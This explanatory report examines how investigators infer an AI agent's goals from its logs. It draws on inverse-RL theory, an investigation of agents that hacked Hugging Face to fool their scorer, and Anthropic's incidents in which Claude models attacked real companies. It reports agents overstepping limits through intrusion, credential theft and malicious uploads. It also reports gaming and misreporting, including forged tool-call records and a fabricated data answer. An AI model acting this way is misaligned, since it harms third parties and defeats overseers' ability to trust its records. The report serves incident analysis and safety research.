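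The agents' everyday behaviour is probably better evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents usually shared discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks, and noticed none that tried to use the others' work without contributing anything.

An analyst could instead treat the whole board as one agent that chose which projects to work on. The agents on the board divided up work, and 9 of 30 chosen at random had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. But they also overwrote one another's files, and one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. In a model with a single group agent, these conflicts would count as random errors.

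The choice also determines how much evidence there is. The board as a whole provides only a single run. Counting the 700 attackers as 700 independent logs would be worse, because the agents mostly ran on the same model and read the same messages. If each decision to join favoured some goal by just 1.1 to 1, multiplying the 700 ratios would give odds of about 10²⁹ to 1, which is far more evidence than the decisions contain.

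### Missing and altered records

To find out how much activity the transcripts missed, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found it for 93 messages and probably identified the source of six others. They estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, had wiped some recent records, and other transcripts stopped early.

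The missing endings matter more than their share of the data suggests, because an agent's final submission is some of the best evidence of how it was trying to pass. Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably before submitting anything, and the investigators didn't look closely at what the others submitted.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A sample chosen this way will tend to overrepresent hacking and underrepresent the work on the scorer, which is what distinguishes the two explanations. The investigators did not learn that agents had successfully falsified some of their records until OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit.

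The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. In their tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest was around nine hours. Even an error of nine hours wouldn't change the main argument about motive, because the agents could already compute flags about two days before the attack began.

At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from the real one. The agents were looking for a way to convince the scorer that they had captured the flag properly. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators found no agent that had rewritten earlier parts of its transcript, but they can't rule it out, and their search missed some falsified calls that they knew about from elsewhere.

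Goal-directedness measures are calculated as if the recorded actions were the real ones. Their noise parameters allow for random mistakes, but an agent that falsifies its log will choose entries that support a particular account. Suppose the last of the eight entries in the backup agent's log had been falsified to read "stop and report" instead of "try the next key". The credential store would lose a match and the assigned backup would gain one, so that single entry would reduce the likelihood ratio in favor of the credential store from 729 to 9.

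Investigators can reduce this risk by comparing an agent's log with records the agent couldn't access and recalculating the score without any doubtful entries. They should still treat the falsification as evidence of motive, because an agent that wanted only the flag had no reason to forge a record of how it got the flag.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The formal measures leave out the evidence the investigators relied on most, which was the agents' reasoning and messages. These revealed the agents' false belief about the scorer, and their behaviour makes little sense without that belief. The reasoning also helps rule out an innocent misreading of the task. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and others joined the attack after making similar remarks. The investigators found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face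 was part of its task, although they checked only 10–30 transcripts for this.

Several facts support giving this reasoning some weight. The agents wrote it as they acted, and much of it was incriminating. They worked hard to falsify their recorded actions, yet a search of all the transcripts found no agent that manipulated its reasoning to fool the scorer. Some agents apparently assumed that the scorer wouldn't see their reasoning. The agents also spent days trying to trick the scorer, which matches the interest in it that they stated in their reasoning.

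But an agent's reasoning can be too vague to establish a motive. The first agent to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden logs that might contain something new and help the others. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. Tagging such reasoning as "information about the scorer" can suggest that an agent had a plan when it had only a vague hope.

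GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used to analyse the agents' reasoning, was also unreliable. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. Its finding that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving humans is therefore weak evidence that they rarely tried to deceive them.

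Outsiders can check only a little of this. Many excerpts of reasoning appear only in paraphrase because OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish just thirty verbatim.

The agents' actions could provide a partial check on the tags. If the primary motives are right, agents tagged as wanting information about the scorer should have searched Hugging Face for the scorer's code and for signs of how it had graded earlier runs, while those tagged as wanting solutions should have searched mainly for their own task. A simple version of inverse planning could test this on the 100 tagged agents without a copy of the network, provided that whoever labelled the searches hadn't seen the tags.

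### Objections to the investigation's scope

OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine, and critics objected that the limits were too narrow. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators saw only one transcript from June, in which an agent discovered an earlier board already in use, so they couldn't study how the agents began collaborating, which some critics considered the most important question.

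The seven agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, both of which bear directly on motive. Axios reports that OpenAI found signs in its own investigation that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour, but the outside team had no mandate to test this.

Other critics questioned the team's independence, since OpenAI could redact the report and decides whether to invite the same people back. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from the credits, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they state otherwise. They add that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they complained of gaps. They concede that using AI to read the transcripts probably introduced errors they didn't catch, but argue that they couldn't have done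 the work in the time available without it.

The investigators write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing published since gives a clear reason to reject their account of the motive. But the evidence for that account comes from records OpenAI selected and a model OpenAI built, and no one has yet tested it by rerunning the agents.

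## Why behaviour alone underdetermines goals

The Hugging Face investigators had to work with gaps, forged entries and a model they couldn't run. But even with a perfect record of what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, investigators couldn't work out its goal without assuming something about how it turns goals into actions. The mathematical results behind this limit come mostly from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers express a goal as a reward function, which is a utility function that assigns a value to each step.

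### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

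Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data can't help. They prove that every reward function is still compatible with every policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy.

Suppose the backup agent can only try another key (K) or stop and report (X) after a refusal, and its log shows that it always does K.

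| Reward for K | Reward for X | Planner | What this describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward | An agent that wants to keep trying keys |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward | An agent that wants to stop, but has a fault that swaps its two commands |
| 0 | 0 | Does K whatever the reward | A script with no goal |

The rows describe a goal, a malfunction and a script, the explanations an investigator most needs to tell apart. They all predict K after every refusal, however long the log is. Reruns can refute a particular script, but not the claim that some script produced the behaviour.

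Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer one of the three pairs in the table over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A programmer who has the policy can build any of the three pairs with a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

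Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward, which add only two minus signs to the description. MEG has the same limitation because it allows negative values of β, so a goal and its opposite get the same score.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than these degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation. The conjecture relies on human biases being messy, and an AI agent might be tidier. The result also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest description.

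They propose adding "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody can derive from behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Inverse planning, the agent-or-device test and MEG make one when they model an agent with a goal as deviating from its best actions only at random. Investigators can check some assumptions without relying on behaviour. For example, they can read the software that relays commands to find out whether a fault swaps two of them.

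### When the model of rationality is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how accurate the planner has to be when it is fixed in advance. In their setup, the analyst assumes one rule for turning rewards into behaviour while the agent follows another. They measure the distance between the inferred reward and the true one on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

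The theorem on small errors covers every continuous model, such as the formula with β, in which a slight change in the reward changes the policy only slightly. For any such model, there are two rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders but produce almost identical policies. A tiny error in the observed policy can therefore lead the analyst to infer nearly the reverse of the true goal.

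The easiest example is an agent whose goal barely affects its choices. With β = 1, an agent that gets 0.01 for K and −0.01 for X does K 50.5% of the time, and an agent with the opposite goal does so 49.5% of the time. An investigator would typically need about 15,000 refusals to reach odds of 20 to 1 between them. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because almost all of a large reward can have no effect on the agent's choices.

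Skalse and Abate also show that an analyst who slightly misjudges how much an agent discounts later rewards can be badly wrong about its goal. Suppose that entering a credential store gives an agent a reward of 90 at once and a penalty of 100 one step later, when an alarm locks its account. If the agent multiplies later rewards and penalties by 0.89, the penalty counts as 89 and it goes in, but at 0.91 the penalty counts as 91 and it stays out. An analyst who assumed 0.91 when the agent used 0.89 would therefore reject the agent's true goal after seeing it go in.

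Errors about the effects of actions are just as serious. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that tries to go right on a slippery grid is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any rightward move, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so they predict the same behaviour there. On a dry grid, where the agent always moves straight, it would receive 1 for going right under the first reward and −1 under the second.

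Skalse and Abate prove that, for both kinds of error, even an arbitrarily small error leaves the analyst unable to guarantee that the inferred reward is closer to the true one than a typical unrelated reward would be. In an incident investigation, the analyst may be wrong about what the agent believed. Anyone who overlooked the Hugging Face agents' false belief about their scorer would make this kind of error.

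By contrast, a wrong value of β does no harm in this setting, because the analyst still recovers the right ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate assume that the analyst knows the exact policy and considers only goals. With the invented log, the investigators had only eight steps and were also comparing the goal with a script, which is why the credential store's probability could vary about seventyfold with the noise level.

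These are worst-case results, since a single problematic pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate don't estimate how often such pairs arise. They suggest that an analyst might avoid them by considering only a restricted set of rewards, such as simple ones, but the set must include the true reward. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), notes that the standard models are known to be wrong in most applications. Investigators therefore have reason to try several models of rationality and report whether the inferred goal changes, but the theory can't yet be used to predict how often it will.

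### An agent's unknown picture of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume the observer knows far more at the start. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and that it always takes the action it considers best. The agent also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watches it. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, which is its picture of why those effects occur.

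Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two world models can fit every earlier observation equally well but make different predictions about these new patients.

| World model | Success of treatment 1 | Success of treatment 0 | The AI's choice |
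|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 40% | 80% | Treatment 0 |

Since the observer can't tell which model the AI has, its next choice is unpredictable, even though its goal is known.

The data still limit the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8 across all the world models that fit, out of a full range of −1 to 1. The limits would be tighter if more than 40% of the earlier patients had already had the new blood pressure. If 95% had, and treatment 1 had worked for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%, the estimated advantage would be at least 0.52, and the observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

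If an observer knows that the agent's setting has changed but not how, no amount of earlier data can rule out any decision the agent might make. Partial information about the new setting can help, and so can having watched the agent in several settings. Suppose a company wants to move its backup agent to another network and asks whether the agent will try keys there too. Investigators can answer only to the extent that they know how the two networks differ.

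Real logs usually contain less information than the theory requires. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has tried every action at least occasionally, so that the observer can see what follows from each. The backup agent never stopped after a refusal, so its log doesn't show what stopping would have achieved. Real agents may also be wrong about the effects of their actions. Allowing the medical AI's probabilities to be off by up to 0.1 widens the range to between −0.55 and 0.88.

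Investigators usually don't know the agent's goal either. Suppose the medical AI has its own measure of health, and that when the official measure indicates health, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The range is then −0.64 to 0.82. If nothing links the two measures, the range is −1 to 1, and the AI's past behaviour gives no information about what it will do next. Assuming that an agent has the goal given in its prompt means assuming such a link.

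An investigator may also want to know whether an agent expected to do harm. Bellot and colleagues show that the agent's behaviour can set limits on how much harm it expected from an action compared with some default action, provided the observer knows how both actions tend to turn out. But behaviour alone can't establish whether the agent believed it was treating a particular group fairly.

### When the observer chooses the environments

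Amin and Singh (2016) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an observer who can place the agent in a series of environments and watch what it does in each.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer might fail to identify a reward. In the first, two rewards differ only in their units or by a constant added everywhere, so an agent would behave identically with either and the observer need not choose between them. In the second, two rewards produce the same behaviour in this environment but different behaviour in another. They prove that an observer who can freely decide where each action leads can remove this second kind of ambiguity, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically.

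A few experiments can be enough to measure how much an agent values an outcome. Suppose the credential store is worth 1 to an agent, an empty machine is worth 0, and we want to find the value of the backup server. We let the agent choose between a route that always leads to the backup server and one that leads to the credential store half the time and to the empty machine otherwise. If it takes the certain route, the backup server is worth more than 0.5 to it, and we can raise the odds of reaching the store to 75% for the next choice. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices locate the value to within 0.01.

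The result assumes that the agent never makes a mistake, understands each new environment and keeps the same reward throughout. Arghal and colleagues consider such assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents. If a fault made the agent always take the worse route, the observer would infer the reverse of its real preferences. Amin and Singh avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise only because they assume a perfect planner.

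They also consider an observer who can choose only from a fixed set of environments. Picking the environment that would reveal the most about the reward each time then works nearly as well as possible. Investigators with a limited budget could choose their reruns this way, starting with the change that would eliminate the most candidate goals. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to identify a reward, with the aim of generalising to new tasks, which a company needs before it redeploys an agent.

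### Utility functions that fit anything

Even in the hopeful case, experiments cannot rule out one possibility, that the agent gets the same reward whatever it does. Such an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so any behaviour is optimal for it. Amin and Singh accept this limit and only require their method to work for agents whose reward depends on what they do.

A constant reward is a minor problem for methods that score goals by how well they predict behaviour, because it predicts random choice. A utility function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it did is a bigger problem, because it predicts any log perfectly. An analyst can try to exclude such functions by restricting the variables they can use, penalising complexity or fixing the candidate goals in advance.

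MEG restricts the utility function's variables by excluding the agent's own actions. This works less well when outcomes record those actions. Many servers keep a history of the commands they receive, and a utility function that can depend on that history can reward any sequence of commands. The restriction also excludes some real motives. For example, an agent trained never to stop working may value continuing for its own sake.

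A complexity penalty would subtract the number of bits needed to describe a goal from the goal's gain over random choice. With four possible actions, specifying each step takes 2 bits.

| What the utility rewards | Gain over random choice | Cost of description | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight logged actions, listed one by one | 16 bits | 16 bits | 0 bits |
| N after OK, K after DENIED | 16 bits | 4 bits | 12 bits |
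| Approaching the credential store (one of two listed goals) | 6.3 bits | 1 bit | 5.3 bits |

The penalty works as intended on the list of actions, which gains nothing. But the retry script rewritten as a goal scores much better than the credential store, because it is short. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. The 1 bit for the credential store is also an underestimate, since it leaves out the bits needed to describe the investigators' map of the network.

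The most practical remedy is for investigators to fix the candidate goals before they open the log. An agent choosing at random among four actions has only a 0.42% chance of matching the best action for a goal stated in advance on at least six of eight steps. If investigators try many goals, a match this good soon stops being surprising. The table shows the chance that a random agent matches at least one goal this well, assuming matches are independent across goals.

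| Candidate goals | Chance of at least one match on six or more steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42% |
| 10 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 98.6% |

Real goals overlap. For example, getting the passwords and copying the customer list may begin with the same steps. With 100 goals, the chance that a random agent matches at least one on six or more steps could be anywhere from 0.42%, if all the goals always required the same actions, to 42%, if no log could match two of them that closely. Investigators can account for testing many goals by requiring a closer match. With 100 independent goals, a random agent matches at least one on seven or more steps 3.7% of the time. The credential store's six matches wouldn't meet that standard.

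The correction is only as accurate as the count of goals considered. Someone who reads the log first and then proposes a single goal may have rejected dozens of others without reporting them, and a language model can suggest a hundred in a few minutes. Even with a complete count, the correction accounts only for goals that fit the log by chance, and doesn't rule out that a retry script produced the behaviour.

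A fixed list can also leave out the true goal, as an early list for the Hugging Face attack probably would have. Investigators should be free to add a goal after reading the log, but they should label it as a late addition and test it on other records, such as a rerun or another agent's log.

### Whether a score can be objective

All these remedies require someone to make choices, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can therefore never be measured objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the model an analyst chose, and reveals no property of the system itself.

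Much of the argument concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse heading for cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. One can keep adding conditions, and many of the resulting goals predict the same path through the maze. Similarly, the backup agent might have wanted any password, an administrator's password, or whatever would let it write the backup.

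Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in too many ways for the goal to leave a recognisable mark. This is suggestive at most because, as they acknowledge, the classifier may have been too weak. They also used raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues decoded some information about an agent's surroundings from its activations while it was working.

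A goal may also lie partly outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with no idea that it is looking for cheese. An agent could likewise look for files with a certain name without representing them as passwords, and a search of its activations for the concept of a password would then find nothing.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and observe how persistent they are or how they respond to norms, without first deciding what goals the agents have. This resembles the reruns that investigators already use. It still requires judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as persistence and whether the simulation is realistic enough.

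Defenders of the measures can accept most of this criticism. The backup agent's log is 81 times as likely under the credential-store goal as under random choice only given a particular list of actions, map and noise rule. Once investigators have stated those, anyone can check the arithmetic, replace an assumption or add a rival explanation. The hypotheses' predictions can also be checked against the next log. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the use of the measures where the underlying assumptions are appropriate, and ask researchers to state those assumptions prominently.

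A goal-directedness score depends on the list of goals used to calculate it. There is no rule for converting a score based on one list into a score based on another, as physicists can convert a speed from one frame of reference to another. Two teams with different lists would have to rescore the log using the same list to compare their results.

This reply makes scores checkable, but it doesn't settle how finely to describe a goal. If "wanted the passwords" and "wanted the passwords to finish the backup" predict the same action at every logged step, they will get the same likelihood however openly the investigators work. The investigators should report them as a single hypothesis, even if the company's lawyers want to know which one was true.

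## From a score to a finding about cause

An investigator who has scored an agent's log still has to say what caused the damage. How much the score helps depends on what the method compared the suspected goal with.

### The methods compared

| Method | Output | Rival explanation | Data needed besides the actions | Is a log enough? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse planning | A probability for each listed goal | The other entries on the list | Priors, a model of the environment and the agent's likely beliefs | Only with those additions | The best entry on a bad list can look almost certain |
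| Agent-or-device test | The probability that the system is an agent | A weighted family of input-output rules | Candidate goals, a definition of context and a model of the environment | Only with those additions | The result changes with the goals and contexts chosen |
| MEG | A score in nats, from zero upwards | Random choice | A working model of the environment and preferably many runs | No | A script can score as high as an agent with a goal |
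| Effort relative to ability | The share of its ability that a model used | Random choice | The model, separate tests of its skills and many runs | No | It covers only goals that one can openly assign |
| Error-incoherence | The share of the error that varies between runs | Consistent error | About 30 reruns and an agreed correct result | No | Rare failures look incoherent even when they are all alike |
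| Interventions in reruns | The change in how often a behaviour occurs | Any explanation that predicts a different response | The model and a rebuilt environment | No | The rerun may differ from the incident |

Investigators can't average these outputs or use one to check another. For the backup agent's log, inverse planning gave the credential store a probability of 98.6% or 1.2%, depending on whether the list included the retry script. The agent-or-device test gave a 22% probability of "agent" when the context was the last response, and MEG gave the credential store 40% of the maximum score. These results don't conflict, because each method compares the goal with something different.

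The first three methods also do not show who supplied the goal. Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices, and MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with chance.

### What a high score would prove

Suppose an agent has damaged a company's systems, and investigators consider three causes: a bug, a person who directed the agent towards the damage, or a goal of the model's own. They choose a measure and decide in advance what counts as a high score. The inputs in the table below are invented.

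| Cause | Probability before scoring | Chance of a high score | Product | Probability after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 33% |
| Human direction | 8% | 90% | 7.2% | 53% |
| The model's own goal | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 13% |

The products add up to 13.5%, the overall chance of a high score. Dividing each product by that total gives the last column, which adds up to 99% because of rounding.

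The high score reduces the probability of a bug from 90% to 33%. Human direction is still four times as probable as the model's own goal, as it was before the scoring, because both causes produce high scores equally often. The headline "investigators find the agent was pursuing a goal" would suggest a rogue model to most readers, but in this example that explanation has a probability of only 13%.

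More scoring would not help distinguish human direction from the model's own goal. A second high score from an independent test with the same error rates would cut the probability of a bug to 3%, but would leave human direction at 78% and the model's own goal at 19%. Two measures calculated from the same log would not be independent, because both would mostly depend on the same well-chosen actions.

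The result also depends heavily on how often bugs score high. If 30% of bugs did, instead of 5%, a bug would remain the most probable cause at 75%, followed by human direction at 20% and the model's own goal at 5%. A rate of 30% is plausible, because a script that retries every refused login can look purposeful.

To separate the two kinds of goal, investigators need evidence about where the goal came from. The prompts show what the user asked for, access records may show that a person was logged in, and web pages or emails that the agent read may contain planted instructions. Suppose, again using invented rates, that investigators find such a trace of human direction in 60% of cases where a human directed the agent and in 1% of cases where no one did. If they find a trace after the high score, the probability of human direction rises to 99%. If they find none, it falls to 32%, and the probability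 that the goal was the model's own rises to 20%.

Finding nothing is less informative when the evidence may have disappeared. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* recommends collecting the shortest-lived evidence first, including the context window, the text available to the model when it acted. A regulator with black-box access usually can't recover injected text, so its failure to find an instruction is only weak evidence that there was none.

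The three causes also leave out the common possibility that an agent pursues its assigned task by means that nobody authorised. In that case, no person directed the damage, and the goal wasn't the model's own. Suppose 10 of the 90 percentage points assigned to a bug belong to this fourth cause instead, and that it also produces a high score 90% of the time.

| Cause | Before scoring | After a high score |
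|---|---|---|
| Bug | 80% | 18% |
| Assigned task, unauthorised means | 10% | 41% |
| Human direction | 8% | 33% |
| The model's own goal | 2% | 8% |

The cause that was missing from the first list is now the most probable one.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic's 2026 incidents belong mainly to that fourth group. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs.

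The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious Python package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped when it realised the company was real.

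Anthropic blamed operational mistakes and the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools) more than the models' alignment. By its account, the models attacked real systems because they believed, arguably with good reason, that the systems were part of a simulation.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and were recklessly willing to cause harm while pursuing a task.

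| Question | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Claude models | Claude models |
| What were they trying to do? | Complete the assigned exercise | Complete the assigned exercise |
| Why did they attack real systems? | Mainly a misconfigured environment and a false belief | The misconfiguration, together with biased reasoning and recklessness |

Only the last row changed. A goal-directedness score is evidence about the middle row, so a high score for finding the flag would have fitted both explanations equally well. Anthropic could not have learned from the score that its first account was too generous to the models.

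The evidence for the revision came largely from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the output of each tool call without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only three points, about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant for the exercise, stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, it should have become more cautious.

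The model did take into account whether its actions were real, though. When the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

Another experiment suggests that some of the model's persistence came from momentum, a tendency to carry on with whatever it was already doing. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder that all other systems were off limits, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. The model spent many of its 1,881 actions hunting for email accounts and phone numbers. That persistence would count as strong evidence of a goal under a formal measure, even though some of it may have been momentum.

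In July, Anthropic took the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign that newer models might behave better, while cautioning that three incidents couldn't establish this. When Anthropic later resampled the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Opus 4.7 needs a separate explanation. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. All these incidents involved the misconfiguration, but it doesn't explain why each model continued.

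The September account could change again. Anthropic was studying its own models, relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and found no single root cause in training. It restarted the runs from partway through, so the models may have continued behaviour already in the transcript. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

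The investigation will also cover a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Because Anthropic held the transcripts, it could easily attribute the incidents it knew about, but it needed two searches to find them all.

### Separate ratings for actor and cause

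*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) rates confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions separately from confidence in the stated cause. Confidence in the cause can be high only if there is a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

They apply the ratings to 18 incidents, grouped into 16 entries. Counting the entries at each level gives the following totals.

| Confidence | Who acted | Why |
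|---|---|---|
| High | 13 | 1 |
| High for some incidents, medium for others | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 7 |
| Low | 1 | 8 |

Only an academic experiment on price-setting agents, in which researchers controlled the conditions, has a high rating for cause. Anthropic's incidents have a high rating for the actor and a medium rating for the cause, with a note that the explanation was revised. The Hugging Face attack has the same two ratings, with a note that its explanation is contested.

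The ratings for what a model did and why it did it can be far apart, as one OpenAI case shows. A model looking for county earnings data searched GitHub for leaked access keys, logged in with one, failed to get the data and then invented nine values. The record leaves little doubt about what the model did, but the only account of why comes from its developer, so the finding about cause is rated low.

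The actor can be uncertain too. An agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent's operator was anonymous at first and came forward later. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence in both the actor and the cause as low. Scoring the post for goal-directedness wouldn't help, because either a hostile operator or a hostile agent could have produced the same text.

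These ratings are judgements and can't supply prior probabilities for the three-cause calculation. Lemieux and Abouzeid selected incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, so their collection contains only cases in which something went wrong. Among their sources, only UK AISI's report gives the total number of runs, with agents taking unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122. Those runs were hacking tests with safeguards switched off, so the rate is weak evidence about an office assistant that deletes a folder.

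### What validation would take

The 5% and 90% in the calculation stand for a measure's error rates. To estimate the real rates, researchers need logs from incidents whose causes they already know. They could produce most of these incidents deliberately.

| Known cause | How researchers could produce it | Error to count |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Break a script, a tool or the agent's memory | A high score without a harmful goal |
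| Human direction | Give the agent a harmful order or plant one in its data | A low score although the agent carried out the order |
| Assigned task, unauthorised means | Block the permitted route and leave a forbidden one open | A high score for some other, sinister goal |
| The model's own goal | Train a model to pursue a hidden goal | A low score although the model pursued it |

The last row is the hardest. A goal that researchers train into a model may be easier to detect than one that arises by accident, so the measured error rate could be too low.

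The people who score the logs should write down the candidate goals, the list of actions and the threshold for a high score before they see any logs. They shouldn't know the cause of each incident or how many incidents had each cause. The logs should also be of similar length across causes. MEG adds up evidence over decisions, so if the attacks had longer logs than the bugs, some of the difference in their scores could come from length rather than goals.

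A small study would leave a lot of uncertainty. If 5 of 100 bugs got a high score, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 11%. With the other inputs unchanged, the probability of a bug given a high score could be from 18% to 53%. Researchers would need roughly 450 bugs to estimate a 5% rate to within two percentage points.

### Rebuilt incidents as a test set

ROGUE-AI, the framework that Wang and colleagues built to reconstruct reported incidents offline, is probably the largest available source of suitable logs. They verified 244 of their 253 reports and judged 199 eligible for reconstruction. They made 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the reported harm in 89% of them, in some cases only with older models or after changing the replication.

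Most replications have a matched control, which keeps the task but removes the feature identified in the report as the cause. In the main runs, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with that feature and in at most 1% without it. This is good evidence about which part of the environment caused the harm. Wang and colleagues have released the session logs, so anyone could score them.

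Their labels fit the causes in the calculation only roughly.

| Closest cause | Root-cause labels | Eligible incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Human direction | Untrusted instruction, untrusted component, manipulation | 104 |
| Mistake or missing check | Unchecked authority, wrong target, instruction disregard, fabrication, failure escalation | 68 |
| Assigned task, unauthorised means | Goal overreach | 27 |
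| Fault in the vendor's infrastructure | Platform flaw | Excluded |
| Order from a malicious owner | Malicious operation | Excluded |
| The model's own goal | No separate label | – |

The exclusions make sense for a study of agents' decisions, but they remove the vendor faults that a test of false alarms would need. In most of the remaining mistakes, an agent competently does its task but misses a hazard. Researchers could use the logs to test whether a measure falsely indicates that such an agent wants to destroy data, but not to test how the measure scores a broken server.

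The sessions in the human-direction group also need to be relabeled according to whether the agent followed the attacker's instructions. In some replications, the user asks the agent to send an email through a mail server that secretly copies every message to an attacker. The attacker caused the leak, but the agent never pursued it, so a low score for leaking data would be correct. Wang and colleagues have done part of this work by removing or changing one element at a time in 208 harmful sessions. In 13 of them, removing an attacker's text at least halved the harm. Even if a measure gave 12 of those 13 a high score, its true detection rate could be from 67% to 99%.

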